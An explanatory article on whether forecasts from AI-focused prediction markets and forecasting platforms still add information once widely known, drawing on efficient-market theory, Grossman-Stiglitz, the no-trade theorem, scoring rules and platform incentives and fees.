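# Whether AI prediction markets and forecasting platforms stay informative once their forecasts are widely known

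## What "priced in" means for a forecast

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens. A price of 30 cents can be read as a probability of roughly 30%. On a forecasting platform, members enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them and scores each member once the outcome is known. The published result, whether a market price or a platform's median, is the consensus forecast. Both kinds of site regularly host questions about artificial intelligence (AI), from which company's model will top a coding ranking in December to what year artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, will arrive.

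When people call a widely known forecast "priced in", they usually make three claims at once, and the well-developed finance theory behind the phrase supports only the claim that nobody can make money from the number. They argue that everybody has seen the number and everybody who could act on it has done so, so a person who reads it today learns nothing. This objection becomes more natural as forecasts circulate more widely, and many people now see them without looking for them. In July 2026, ChatGPT was already displaying odds from the exchange Kalshi on World Cup football matches (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*).

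### Four sources of AI forecasts

Metaculus asks its members for probabilities directly and takes the median, with more weight on recent answers. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, the company stresses that it is not a prediction market, since its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. Its best-known AI question asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. In mid-2026, the median answer from about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030, within a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The criteria, which also appear in a Manifold market that copies the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, include a single software system reliably passing a two-hour Turing test. Participants in the test may send text, images and audio, and judges are instructed to ask difficult questions as they try to tell the system from a person.

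Manifold runs markets in play money and gives each new user 1,000 units of it. One of its contracts, Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, follows a futures price for the stock-market value of the AI company Anthropic, which stood at $1,739 billion on 18 November 2026. (That contract quotes a dollar value rather than a probability.)

Traders bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, which Drew, in The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI*, called the two biggest prediction markets. Kalshi, a US exchange, certifies in a rule filing with the federal commodities regulator that it complies with the Commodity Exchange Act. One of its contracts asks which company's model will lead the coding table of the benchmark site LiveBench on 31 December 2026. In late August traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧*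 (2026). On 10 October, Polymarket traders put the chance that the "AI bubble" bursts by the end of 2026 at 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

Prices translate into probabilities a little less exactly than these figures suggest. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, the site displayed a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents to buy, and No cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is the same bet as selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and the displayed 65.5 is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. A trader who believed the true chance was 67% would therefore have disagreed with the displayed figure but expected to lose money by buying either side.

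The exact event a contract pays on also matters. Kalshi's question about OpenAI and AGI pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed it at 44% for "before 2030" in the spring of 2026. Polymarket's version, on Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, also depends on an announcement. OpenAI could make one without a system that passes the Metaculus test, and another company's system could pass the test while OpenAI announced nothing, so forecasts of the announcement should not be averaged with forecasts based on the test.

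### The efficient market hypothesis

The theory behind "priced in" is the efficient market hypothesis. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) defines an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information, a definition economists still use. Competition among traders produces this result. A trader with evidence that a contract priced at 40 cents is worth 55 will keep buying until the price reaches 55, when the evidence no longer offers a profit.

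Which information counts as available is the part that varies, and Fama sorted the tests of the hypothesis accordingly:

- **Weak form:** prices reflect the history of past prices. No one can profit from chart patterns.
- **Semi-strong form:** prices reflect everything obviously public, such as earnings reports. For an AI contract this would include benchmark tables, company announcements and the Metaculus median.
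- **Strong form:** prices reflect private information too, so that even an insider has no advantage.

Fama thought the evidence from share prices supported the weak and semi-strong forms and found limited evidence against the strong form. Share prices do seem to miss some inside information. The economist John Cochrane, in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize*, notes that they usually jump when inside information comes out, which they would not do if they already contained it. Prediction markets on AI probably miss some inside information too. Drew reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and bets on a single OpenAI model release had come to nearly $10 million.

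To make the hypothesis testable, Fama wrote it as a statement about expected values. If Φ is the information that the price reflects, then the difference between tomorrow's price and the price expected from Φ averages zero, given Φ. No trading rule based only on Φ can therefore earn more, on average, than the normal return for its risk. For a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens, the price equals the probability of the event given Φ, ignoring risk and the interest lost while the money is tied up.

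While traders were bidding near 60 cents for Anthropic in the LiveBench contract, a panel of eight experts gave it a median chance of 35.0%, with OpenAI slightly ahead at 36.7%. If the panel was right, anyone could have bought No on Anthropic for about 40 cents with a 65% chance of collecting a dollar, for an expected profit of about 25 cents. Semi-strong efficiency rules out such a profit from public information, so someone who believes in it has to hold that the panel's published view was no better than the price. They don't have to believe that Anthropic will win, or even that 60% would have seemed a good estimate to someone who knew what the companies were about to release.

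### Scores, calibration and predictable revisions

Two scores are commonly used to check probability forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

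Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Under the log score, for example, someone who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* = *q*.

The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would, within the year, solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. AI did solve one, and Alexander (2026) cites the forecast among the field's failures in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of −3.00, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and −0.69.

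One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Forecasts have to be checked over many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Metaculus reports that its community forecast roughly meets this standard. But if 40% of the questions in a category turn out Yes, a forecaster who answers 40% to every one is perfectly calibrated, even though those forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

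Under the martingale property, a rational forecast should equal the average of its possible later values, weighted by their probabilities. Nobody can then predict from what is known today whether the forecast will rise or fall on average. Suppose a forecast is 40% and next month's news will move it to either 70% or 20%. The chance of the move to 70% must be 40%, because 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40. If a larger chance were reasonable, the forecast should already be higher.

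When forecasts keep missing in the same direction, their next revision is predictable, and forecasts of AI progress seem to have this problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. However, Todd's comparison has the benefit of hindsight, and it covers people's forecasts, which may differ from what exchange prices implied.

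### Accuracy, added information and profit

With these tools we can distinguish the three claims. A forecast is *accurate* if it scores well against outcomes. It has *incremental information* for a reader if adding it to what they already know raises their expected score. It is *profitable* if someone can trade on it at a price that does not yet reflect it.

Suppose a public trend model gives some AI event a 40% chance, while a platform publishes 55%. Suppose also that the platform is right on average in such cases, so that 55% of these events happen. A reader who moves from 40% to 55% gains, in expected log score,

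0.55 ln(0.55/0.40) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.60) ≈ 0.046 nats,

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. In Brier terms the gain is (0.55 − 0.40)², or 0.0225. Now suppose the platform only repeats the model's 40%, and 40% of the events happen. It is no less calibrated than before, and the reader's gain is zero.

The model can be perfectly calibrated in both situations. If the platform publishes 55% for half of the events the model puts at 40%, and 25% for the other half, and both figures are accurate, then 40% of all these events happen, as the model implied. Checking calibration alone would not reveal that the platform has separated the more likely events from the less likely ones while the model has not.

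Now suppose the platform is a market where contracts are on sale at the published figure. The table adds two cases in which that figure is wrong. Its last column shows the average profit, before fees, of a trader who knows how often such events really happen.

| Situation | Published forecast | Events that happen | Forecast's expected log score | Reader's gain over the 40% model | Trader's profit per $1 contract |
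|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd knows something the model lacks | 55% | 55% | −0.688 | +0.046 | 0 |
| Crowd repeats a model that is right | 40% | 40% | −0.673 | 0 | 0 |
| Crowd repeats a model that misses something | 40% | 55% | −0.734 | 0 | 15 cents |
| Crowd overreacts to a rumour | 55% | 40% | −0.718 | −0.045 | 15 cents |

Efficiency requires a zero in the profit column but doesn't constrain the others. The crowd that knows something and the crowd that repeats a correct model both meet this requirement, but only the first is useful to a person who already has the model. The crowd that repeats the model even has the better score, because an event with a 40% chance is slightly easier to predict than one with a 55% chance. So neither a good accuracy record nor zero profit shows whether a forecast adds anything.

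The condition that removes the profit from trading on a forecast also makes the forecast worth reading. Suppose a reader's earlier probability is *p*, the market price is *q*, and events happen with frequency *q* whatever *p* was. Buying at *q* then returns *q* on average, so the expected profit is zero. But a reader who moves from *p* to *q* improves their Brier score by (*q* − *p*)² on average, which is positive whenever the two numbers differ. An outsider therefore learns most from a market that is efficient in the strong form, where the price already reflects what insiders know and nobody can profit by trading on it.

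Efficiency also does not guarantee that a forecast will be close to what happens. Cochrane says nobody should expect an efficient market to be clairvoyant. If no one has evidence that a proof is near, an efficient price for that proof will be low, and it will look wrong if the proof appears a week later.

The objection still has some merit. How much a forecast adds depends on what the reader already knows, and a widely known forecast soon becomes part of that. Someone who read 55% yesterday gains nothing from reading 55% today, and neither does a trend model that already includes the platform's number. For a newcomer, the natural baseline is much weaker. An older comparison, *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, used Laplace's rule of succession as its baseline. The rule estimates the chance of a Yes as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* Yes answers in *n* earlier questions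 of the same category. Across all questions, the rule had a Brier score of 0.247 and the Metaculus community 0.127. On AI questions the scores were 0.248 and 0.210, so the community still improved on the rule, but only by about a third as much.

Metaculus has nothing to buy, so its forecasts can be profitable only to someone who trades on them elsewhere, on an exchange or in the stock market. Strictly, a forecast is "priced in" when traders there have already used it. The term says little about where the forecast came from. Somebody had to find whatever moved the crowd from 40% to 55%, and that takes effort. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that nobody would have reason to make that effort if prices always revealed everything it uncovered.

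## Why a price cannot contain all costly information

In 1976 Sanford Grossman published a proof that a share price can combine traders' separate information so well that it guides each trader better than their own information does. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he also saw the problem this creates when information is costly. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* models that problem and shows how to calculate how much information ends up in the price.

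### The model

There are two assets. The safe one pays back each dollar invested (the original allows any fixed interest rate). The risky one pays

*u* = *θ* + *ε*.

Each trader can learn *θ* through research at a cost *c*, but nobody can know *ε* in advance. The two are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ<sub>θ</sub>² and σ<sub>ε</sub>², and the ratio *n* = σ<sub>θ</sub>²/σ<sub>ε</sub>² measures the quality of the research. For a contract on an AI company's market value, *θ* might be what a diligent analyst could work out about the company's sales, and *ε* whatever happens afterwards.

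All traders dislike risk equally. Their utility from final wealth *W* is −e^(−*aW*), and a larger *a* means more risk aversion. With *a* = 1, a trader would give up 50 cents to be rid of a normally distributed risk with a standard deviation of one dollar. Trading then runs as follows:

1. Each trader decides whether to pay *c*. A fraction λ of them pay and learn *θ*.
2. The supply of the risky asset per trader, *x*, varies at random around its average with standard deviation σ<sub>x</sub>. The uninformed cannot observe it.
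3. Traders decide how much they would buy at each price, and the price *P* settles where their total demand equals the supply.

The random supply, *x*, represents trading by people with reasons other than information, such as an employee hedging a stake in the company or a fan backing a favourite. Economists call them noise traders. On a prediction market every Yes contract has a matching No, so the average supply is zero, and *x* is best read as noise traders' net selling.

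An informed trader buys (*θ* − *P*)/(*a*σ<sub>ε</sub>²) units, which is the expected profit per unit divided by risk aversion times the remaining variance. An uninformed trader follows the same rule but has to estimate *u* from the price alone. Call that trader's demand *X*(*P*). The market clears when

λ(*θ* − *P*)/(*a*σ<sub>ε</sub>²) + (1 − λ)*X*(*P*) = *x*.

Everybody sees *P* and can work out *X*(*P*). If we move everything that depends only on *P* to one side, what remains on the other is *θ* − (*a*σ<sub>ε</sub>²/λ)*x*. This combination is all that the price reveals. An uninformed trader who sees a low price can't tell whether the researchers found bad news or somebody happened to sell a lot. The informativeness of the price is its squared correlation with *θ*:

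ρ² = σ<sub>θ</sub>² / (σ<sub>θ</sub>² + (*a*σ<sub>ε</sub>²/λ)²σ<sub>x</sub>²).

At ρ² = 1 anyone can infer *θ* exactly from the price, and at ρ² = 0 the price contains no information about *θ*. ρ² rises when more traders are informed, and it falls when noise increases and λ stays the same.

### How many traders pay for research

But λ doesn't stay the same. If informed traders ended up better off after paying *c*, others would start paying. If they ended up worse off, some would stop. So unless everybody pays or nobody does, the two groups must have the same expected utility, and Grossman and Stiglitz prove that this happens when

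*ac* = ½ ln [Var(*u* | *P*) / Var(*u* | *θ*)].

The left side is the cost of research, scaled by risk aversion. The right side measures how much uncertainty the research removes beyond what the price has already removed. For a normally distributed payoff, the right side equals the gain in expected log score (the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the outcome) from adding *θ* to a forecast that already uses the price. In equilibrium, a forecaster who knows the price can therefore gain exactly *ac* nats of expected log score by also learning *θ*.

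The variance left after learning *θ* is σ<sub>ε</sub>², and the variance left after seeing only the price is σ<sub>ε</sub>² + (1 − ρ²)σ<sub>θ</sub>². Substituting these gives

1 − ρ² = (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*.

The amount of noise does not appear in this formula. For example, suppose *a* = 1, both variances are 1 (so *n* = 1), the cost is 0.05 and supply noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 1 − ρ² = e^0.1 − 1 ≈ 0.105, so ρ² is about 0.895. Substituting this into the earlier formula for ρ² gives λ ≈ 0.29. The table changes one input at a time.

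| Case | Cost *c* | Noise σ<sub>x</sub> | Traders who pay | ρ² | Log-score gain from adding *θ* to the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 0.1 | 29% | 0.895 | 0.050 |
| Half the cost | 0.025 | 0.1 | 43% | 0.949 | 0.025 |
| Twice the noise | 0.05 | 0.2 | 58% | 0.895 | 0.050 |
| Four times the noise | 0.05 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.862 | 0.065 |
| Better research (*n* = 3, same total variance) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 21% | 0.965 | 0.050 |
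| Research too expensive | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0% | 0 | 0.347 |

Doubling the noise doubles the number of informed traders and leaves ρ² unchanged. Noise hides the informed traders' activity, so each of them earns more at first, and the higher earnings draw in others until the price is as informative as before. The two effects cancel exactly because σ<sub>x</sub> and λ enter the formula for ρ² only as the ratio σ<sub>x</sub>/λ. Once everybody is informed, which in this example happens when the noise reaches about 0.34, more noise makes the price less informative.

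Cheaper research makes the price more informative, and this would also be true if the savings came from AI models that make forecasts at low cost. Better research also makes the price more informative, although in this example fewer traders then pay for it, because uninformed traders can learn so much from the price for free.

### Why the market breaks down without noise

Without any noise, the price reveals *θ* completely if anybody pays for research, so each informed trader could save *c* by reading the price instead. If nobody pays, the price contains no information about *θ*, and at a cost of 0.05 any single trader would gain by finding it out. No value of λ is stable, so the market has no equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz show that this happens whenever research is cheap enough for one trader to want it when nobody else has it, which in the example means a cost below 0.347.

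Despite this breakdown, a market doesn't need much noise to be informative. With noise of 0.01 instead of 0.1, only 2.9% of traders pay for information, and ρ² is still 0.895. But trade shrinks. When the average supply is zero, the number of units that informed traders typically exchange with everyone else (its standard deviation, per head of the whole market) falls from about 0.067 to 0.009. Traders trade mostly because their beliefs differ, and when almost all of them rely on the same price, they believe nearly the same thing. Running a market costs money, so it will probably close for lack of business before the noise reaches zero.

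Markets also become thin when research is so expensive that almost nobody does any. An outsider therefore can't tell from low trading volume whether a price contains nearly all the relevant information or almost none.

The paper also considers an extra contract, similar to a prediction market, that pays one dollar if *u* turns out above its average. Under weak assumptions, the contract's price and the asset's price would together reveal *θ*, and the equilibrium would disappear again. In the model, opening a noiseless prediction market beside a stock market removes the reward for research in both.

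### What a reader of prices can conclude

In the starting case, 71% of traders know only the price, but it is still very useful to them. It reduces the variance they face from 2 to about 1.105, and paying for research would only reduce it to 1. In log-score terms, the price gives them 0.297 of the 0.347 nats that research could provide. Each trader learns this much from the price even though the others have seen it too.

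Traders who haven't done the research also can't make money by correcting the price. They know that it misses about a tenth of the variance in *θ*, but not whether it is too high or too low today. The researchers do know, and on average their trading gains just pay for the research. The model therefore predicts that an expert will beat the market by a small margin. A margin much larger than the cost of the expert's work would be evidence that something is keeping informed traders out.

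Fama accepted most of this in a 1991 sequel to his review of efficient markets. He called the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false" because information and trading always cost something. In the weaker version he offered, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earns. He kept the extreme version as a benchmark because it lets researchers avoid estimating those costs.

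Even at ρ² = 1, the price in the example leaves half the variance of *u* unexplained, because no research can reveal *ε*. For a question such as when AGI will arrive, *ε* may account for most of the variance, in which case no amount of trading would make the forecast precise. An outsider also can't infer ρ² from the price alone, because ρ² depends on how much research costs, how good it is and how much risk traders will bear.

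The model covers only markets. On a platform without trading, such as Metaculus, the reason to do research has to come from somewhere else.

### The no-trade theorem

Noise also explains why anybody would accept an informed trader's offer. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions nobody would. In their example, two people consider an even-money bet of one dollar on whether an event happens. The evidence can take five forms, and neither person can tell all five apart.

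| Evidence | Probability | Chance of Yes | Yes bettor confuses it with | No bettor confuses it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 2 | nothing |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | nothing | 4 |

Suppose the evidence is 3. The Yes bettor knows only that it is 3 or 4, so they put the chance of Yes at two thirds. The No bettor knows only that it is 2 or 3, so they put the chance of No at two thirds. If neither reasons any further, both accept the bet.

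If both people consider why the other is willing to bet, they won't bet. If the evidence were 1, the No bettor would know it and refuse. So a Yes bettor who sees "1 or 2" and finds a willing opponent can conclude that the evidence is 2, where Yes has only a 25% chance, and should refuse. By the same reasoning, a No bettor who sees "4 or 5" should refuse. The Yes bettor who sees "3 or 4" can therefore conclude that the opponent will accept only if the evidence is 3, where the bet is a coin flip, so anyone even slightly averse to risk would refuse.

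The theorem generalises this. Suppose that traders have already shared out risks as well as they can, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have common knowledge that everybody finds a proposed trade acceptable (each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on). Then new private information gives risk-averse traders no reason to trade. Prices can still move, and Milgrom and Stokey show that the change in prices "swamps" each trader's private information, so traders who have seen the change can ignore their own signal. They end their paper by asking, as Grossman and Stiglitz had, why anybody would gather information they cannot profit from.

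Noise traders break the first condition because they have some other reason to trade and will accept a slightly bad price. In a survey, Dow and Gorton describe them as a theoretical device that economists introduced to solve this problem. On AI questions, the condition about interpretation probably fails too. Two people can see the same benchmark result, disagree about what it implies for AGI, and each think they have the better side of a bet, even if neither has private information.

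Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price, when it should explain how that price forms. Grossman and Stiglitz partly answered this, at least for their own model, by having uninformed traders learn how prices relate to payoffs over many rounds. That is plausible for a contract that resolves every month, but much less so for one on the arrival of AGI. AGI will arrive only once, so traders can't learn from earlier rounds how far to trust the price.

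### Can a market do without noise traders?

Several economists have tried to preserve the incentive for research without assuming that some people trade for reasons unrelated to information. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, traces the paradox to the utility function. Traders with exponential utility buy in proportion to the gap between their log-odds and the market's, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The market's log-odds are therefore an average of the traders'. Independent evidence also combines by adding log-odds, so the price preserves all of it.

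When traders have logarithmic utility, and so stake more as they get richer, the price instead averages their probabilities. Suppose three such traders with equal wealth start from 50%, receive independent evidence and have not yet learned from the price. If their beliefs are 90%, 50% and 50%, the price is about 63%, although the pooled evidence supports 90%. If all three believe 63.3%, the price is the same, but the pooled evidence supports only 84%. Nobody can distinguish the two cases from the price alone, so private information keeps some value. Breugem finds numerically that this still holds when traders learn from prices.

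The argument seems right in principle, but the effect is small in the simplest case. With three similar groups of traders, the price fails to reflect about 1% of the variation in the pooled evidence, and this share shrinks as the number of groups grows. It can reach 60% when the traders most willing to take risks are also the worst informed. These traders affect the price much as noise traders do, although they are rational.

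*The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Muendler, 2005) drops the assumption of infinitely many investors. With a finite number, one investor may buy information even though the price then reveals it to everyone, because the information helps that investor decide how much to save. So it is not always impossible for a price to reveal costly information fully. This seems less likely to work in a prediction market, where the benefit would have to come from holding the asset and the average holding is zero.

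*On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) models an asset that is worth different amounts to different traders, as when banks bid for central-bank money. Each trader can then learn things about their own valuation that the price doesn't reveal, so research stays worth paying for even when the price perfectly pools information about the value they share. As valuations become more alike, the paradox returns, because a fully informative price leaves traders no reason to pay for research. A contract that pays everyone the same dollar is close to the case of identical valuations, except for traders who use it to hedge.

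A sponsor can also pay for the information directly. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, study a market without noise traders in which an automated market maker rewards each trader for moving the price closer to the truth. For contracts that pay a different amount in every possible situation, they find that prices abruptly start to pool all the information once research becomes cheap enough, whereas an average of traders' opinions improves smoothly as the cost falls.

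The price of a Yes/No contract can fail to combine what traders know. Suppose a contract pays $1 if exactly one of two companies releases a model this month, and each company independently has a 50% chance of doing so. One trader knows the first company's plans and another knows the second's. Each still values the contract at 50 cents, so neither moves the price, although together they know the answer. In Galanis and Mikhalishchev's analysis, contracts with several ways to end in Yes and several ways to end in No may fail to pool information even when research costs almost nothing.

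### Other assumptions, and markets in the laboratory

The formula for ρ² depends on assumptions that later papers have changed. All informed traders in the model learn the same *θ*. Diamond and Verrecchia (1981) gave each trader a different signal and found that the price pools the signals only partially, so each trader's own signal remains useful. Manzano and Vives (2010) showed that there may be several equilibria when the errors in those signals are correlated. In *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies*, Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015) found that even the original model has several equilibria. The price moves continuously only in the standard one. The others have jumps and crashes, where a small change in the market can greatly change what uninformed traders believe. The result that noise leaves ρ² unchanged is therefore a property of one equilibrium, and the broader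 claim that research needs a reward is better supported.

Experiments also cast doubt on the condition that informed and uninformed traders do equally well. In *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets* (Page and Siemroth, 2017), participants could buy information before trading, and they bought too much. After paying for it, informed traders lost money on average, and their losses didn't shrink over time. If real traders behave like this, more people do research than the model predicts, which should make prices more informative than the formula implies.

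*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices contained almost all the public information but less than half of the private information that traders held. In *Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2018) varied the cost of signals across six treatments and concluded that markets fail to pool information when it is costly. These results make the ρ² of 0.895 in the worked example look optimistic for private research, even where people are willing to overpay for it. Prices are much more likely to reflect a benchmark table that anyone can read for free.

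## What forecasters and traders earn by adding information

Manifold, Metaculus and the real-money exchanges all reward a forecaster who works out that an AI event has a 55% chance when the consensus forecast is 40%. They differ more in how much they reward someone who repeats a consensus that is already right.

### Play money on Manifold

Traders on Manifold can always deal with an automated market maker, a program that uses a formula to offer both sides of a bet. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an older document, describes the formula. The program holds a pool of Yes and No shares, each of which pays one mana, Manifold's play money, if its side wins. In a market that opened at 50%, the program keeps the number of Yes shares times the number of No shares constant. The price of a Yes share is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

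Suppose the creator put in 100 mana, which became 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, and earlier bets have moved the price to 40%. The pool then holds about 122 Yes shares and 82 No shares. The forecaster bets 29 mana and receives 61 Yes shares, which moves the price to 55%. At that probability, the shares are worth 33.5 mana on average, so the expected profit is about 4.6 mana. This profit comes out of the pool, so the creator in effect pays for the forecaster's information.

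A trader who also believes 55% and arrives a minute later can't earn anything. Another 10 mana would buy 17.5 shares, worth only 9.6 mana on average, because the bet itself pushes the price above 55%. Real-money markets work the same way. *Play Money And Reputation Systems* points out that people make money in them only insofar as they are better than whoever takes the other side.

Mana is valuable mostly for the reputation it brings. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one trader described their balance as a way to track how well they predict, and saw little reason to buy more mana. Reputation is enough to get many people to trade, but probably not to get them to spend a week on research.

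### Scores and prizes on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two main scores, both based on the log score. For a Yes/No question, the baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero and a perfect one scores 100. The peer score is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's log score and the average log score of everybody else on the question, so the peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

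If everyone else stays at 40%, the forecaster who says 55% expects a peer score of 4.6. A Manifold pool of 100 gave almost the same number because, near 50%, Manifold's formula rewards a price change much as a log score would. The same forecaster expects a baseline score of only 0.7, though someone who repeats the wrong 40% would lose 5.9 points on average.

Repeating a correct consensus, however, can earn many baseline points. If the median is 90% and the event really has a 90% chance, anyone who copies the median expects 53 points, the same as the forecasters who did the work. The baseline leaderboard adds these points up, so a member can climb it by copying the median on many easy questions.

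Copying earns peer points too. If three forecasters give 20%, 40% and 60% for an event whose true chance is 40%, a fourth who copies the median can expect a peer score of about 6.2, more than the original forecaster earned for finding new evidence. Metaculus acknowledges that members could get decent scores this way, and many tournament questions therefore start with a hidden period, when nobody can see the community's forecast. This period can count for half or all of a question's weight.

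Scores are also averaged over time. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, and after five days the others move from 40% to the forecaster's 55%. The forecaster was ahead for only a twentieth of the 100 days, so the expected peer score falls from 4.6 to about 0.23.

Metaculus tournaments divide the prize pool in proportion to the square of each participant's total peer score. A total of 200 earns four times as much as a total of 100, a negative total earns nothing, and Metaculus no longer pays prizes under $50. Squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question, but it also rewards luck. If a total has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its square averages *μ*² + *σ*², so forecasters can raise their expected prize by making forecasts more extreme than their beliefs. Over *n* similar, independent questions, *μ*² grows with *n*² and *σ*² only with *n*, so this incentive weakens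 as *n* grows. AI questions are often not independent, since one model release can settle several of them, and Metaculus gives groups of related questions less weight.

Sempere and a co-author found that contests that reward only the top few forecasters have a related problem, because finishing near the top is a different goal from being accurate, especially when there are few questions.

Metaculus offers a modest $5,000 in total for each Metaculus Cup, a four-month tournament that it runs three times a year. A question about AGI can't fit into four months, so its forecasters work mainly for a place on a leaderboard, and they may wait years for it. Their scores also shrink if the question resolves early. If a question is due to close in 20 years and the event happens after four, the remaining 16 years count as zero, which cuts every score to a fifth. Without this rule, people could improve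 their scores on questions that can resolve early only as Yes by starting with high forecasts and lowering them later.

### Order books, fees and faster money

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the forecaster buys from other traders through an order book, a list of standing offers. If the probability is 55%, buying Yes at 40 cents earns an average of 15 cents per contract before fees. Kalshi charges the person who accepts an offer 0.07 × *p*(1 − *p*) dollars per contract, where *p* is the price in dollars, which comes to 1.7 cents for a 40-cent contract. Polymarket uses the same formula with a rate of 0.05 for technology markets, up from 0.04 before 20 November 2026, so its fee is 1.2 cents. A trader who believes 55% and accepts an offer at 55 cents expects to lose the fee. Because of these fees, accepting an offer to correct an error of a point or so is not worthwhile.

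Traders can avoid most of the fee by posting an offer and waiting. In a test by the trading service River Markets, an order for 50,000 Kalshi contracts cost $598 in fees when it accepted existing offers and $155 when it waited. Polymarket charges nothing for posted offers, and its *Liquidity Rewards* pay people to keep offers close to the midpoint price. These payments are the closest the exchanges come to rewarding people for repeating the consensus. People who post offers can still lose money, because somebody with fresh news can accept an old offer before its owner withdraws it.

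The forecaster's total profit depends on how many contracts others will sell below 55 cents. At 13.3 cents of profit each, the forecaster must buy about 7,500 contracts to recover $1,000 spent on research. But research is getting much cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports paying $8 for a forecast from the company FutureSearch, whose AI took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At the same profit per contract, recovering that $8 takes only about 60 contracts.

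Alexander also met the founder of a forecasting company whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, a 57,000-fold gain. If the AI reinvested everything and earned 15% a round, it needed about 78 rounds, averaging less than three days each. Skilled traders with limited capital therefore have a strong incentive to choose questions that resolve within days, because a ten-year contract offers only one round.

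### Prices that nobody gains by correcting

Buying Yes at a price *p* ties up *p* dollars until the question resolves in *T* years. If the trader could earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere, the same money would have grown to *p*(1 + *r*)^*T*. The contract pays a dollar with probability *q*, so buying Yes makes sense only if

*q*/*p* > (1 + *r*)^*T*.

A No contract costs 1 − *p*, so buying No makes sense only if

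(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) > (1 + *r*)^*T*.

With *q* = 30%, *T* = 10 and *r* = 4%, the right-hand side is 1.48. Trading is worthwhile only if Yes costs less than 20.3 cents or No costs less than 47.3 cents, which means a Yes price above 52.7 cents. At Yes prices between 20.3 and 52.7 cents, a trader who knows the true probability does better by leaving the money where it is.

The width of this no-trade band is 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*, or about 32 points here, regardless of the true probability. For an event with a 5% chance, the band runs from 3.4% to 35.8%. A price of 30% would be six times the true probability, but nobody could profit by correcting it.

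Interest on positions narrows the band. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to US customers with an average balance of at least $250. If the price does not change and the interest stays in the account, the right-hand side becomes 1 + (1 + *r*)^*T* − (1 + *i*)^*T*, where *i* is the interest rate on the position. With an interest-free loan of a fraction *f* of the stake, it becomes 1 + (1 − *f*)[(1 + *r*)^*T* − 1]. The table shows the band for an event with a 30% chance, ignoring fees and risk.

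| Contract | Return available elsewhere | Help from the platform | Prices at which neither side gains | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | none | 28.8%–32.7% | 3.8 |
| 4 years | 4% | none | 25.6%–40.2% | 14.5 |
| 10 years | 4% | none | 20.3%–52.7% | 32.4 |
| 10 years | 4% | loan of half the stake | 24.2%–43.6% | 19.4 |
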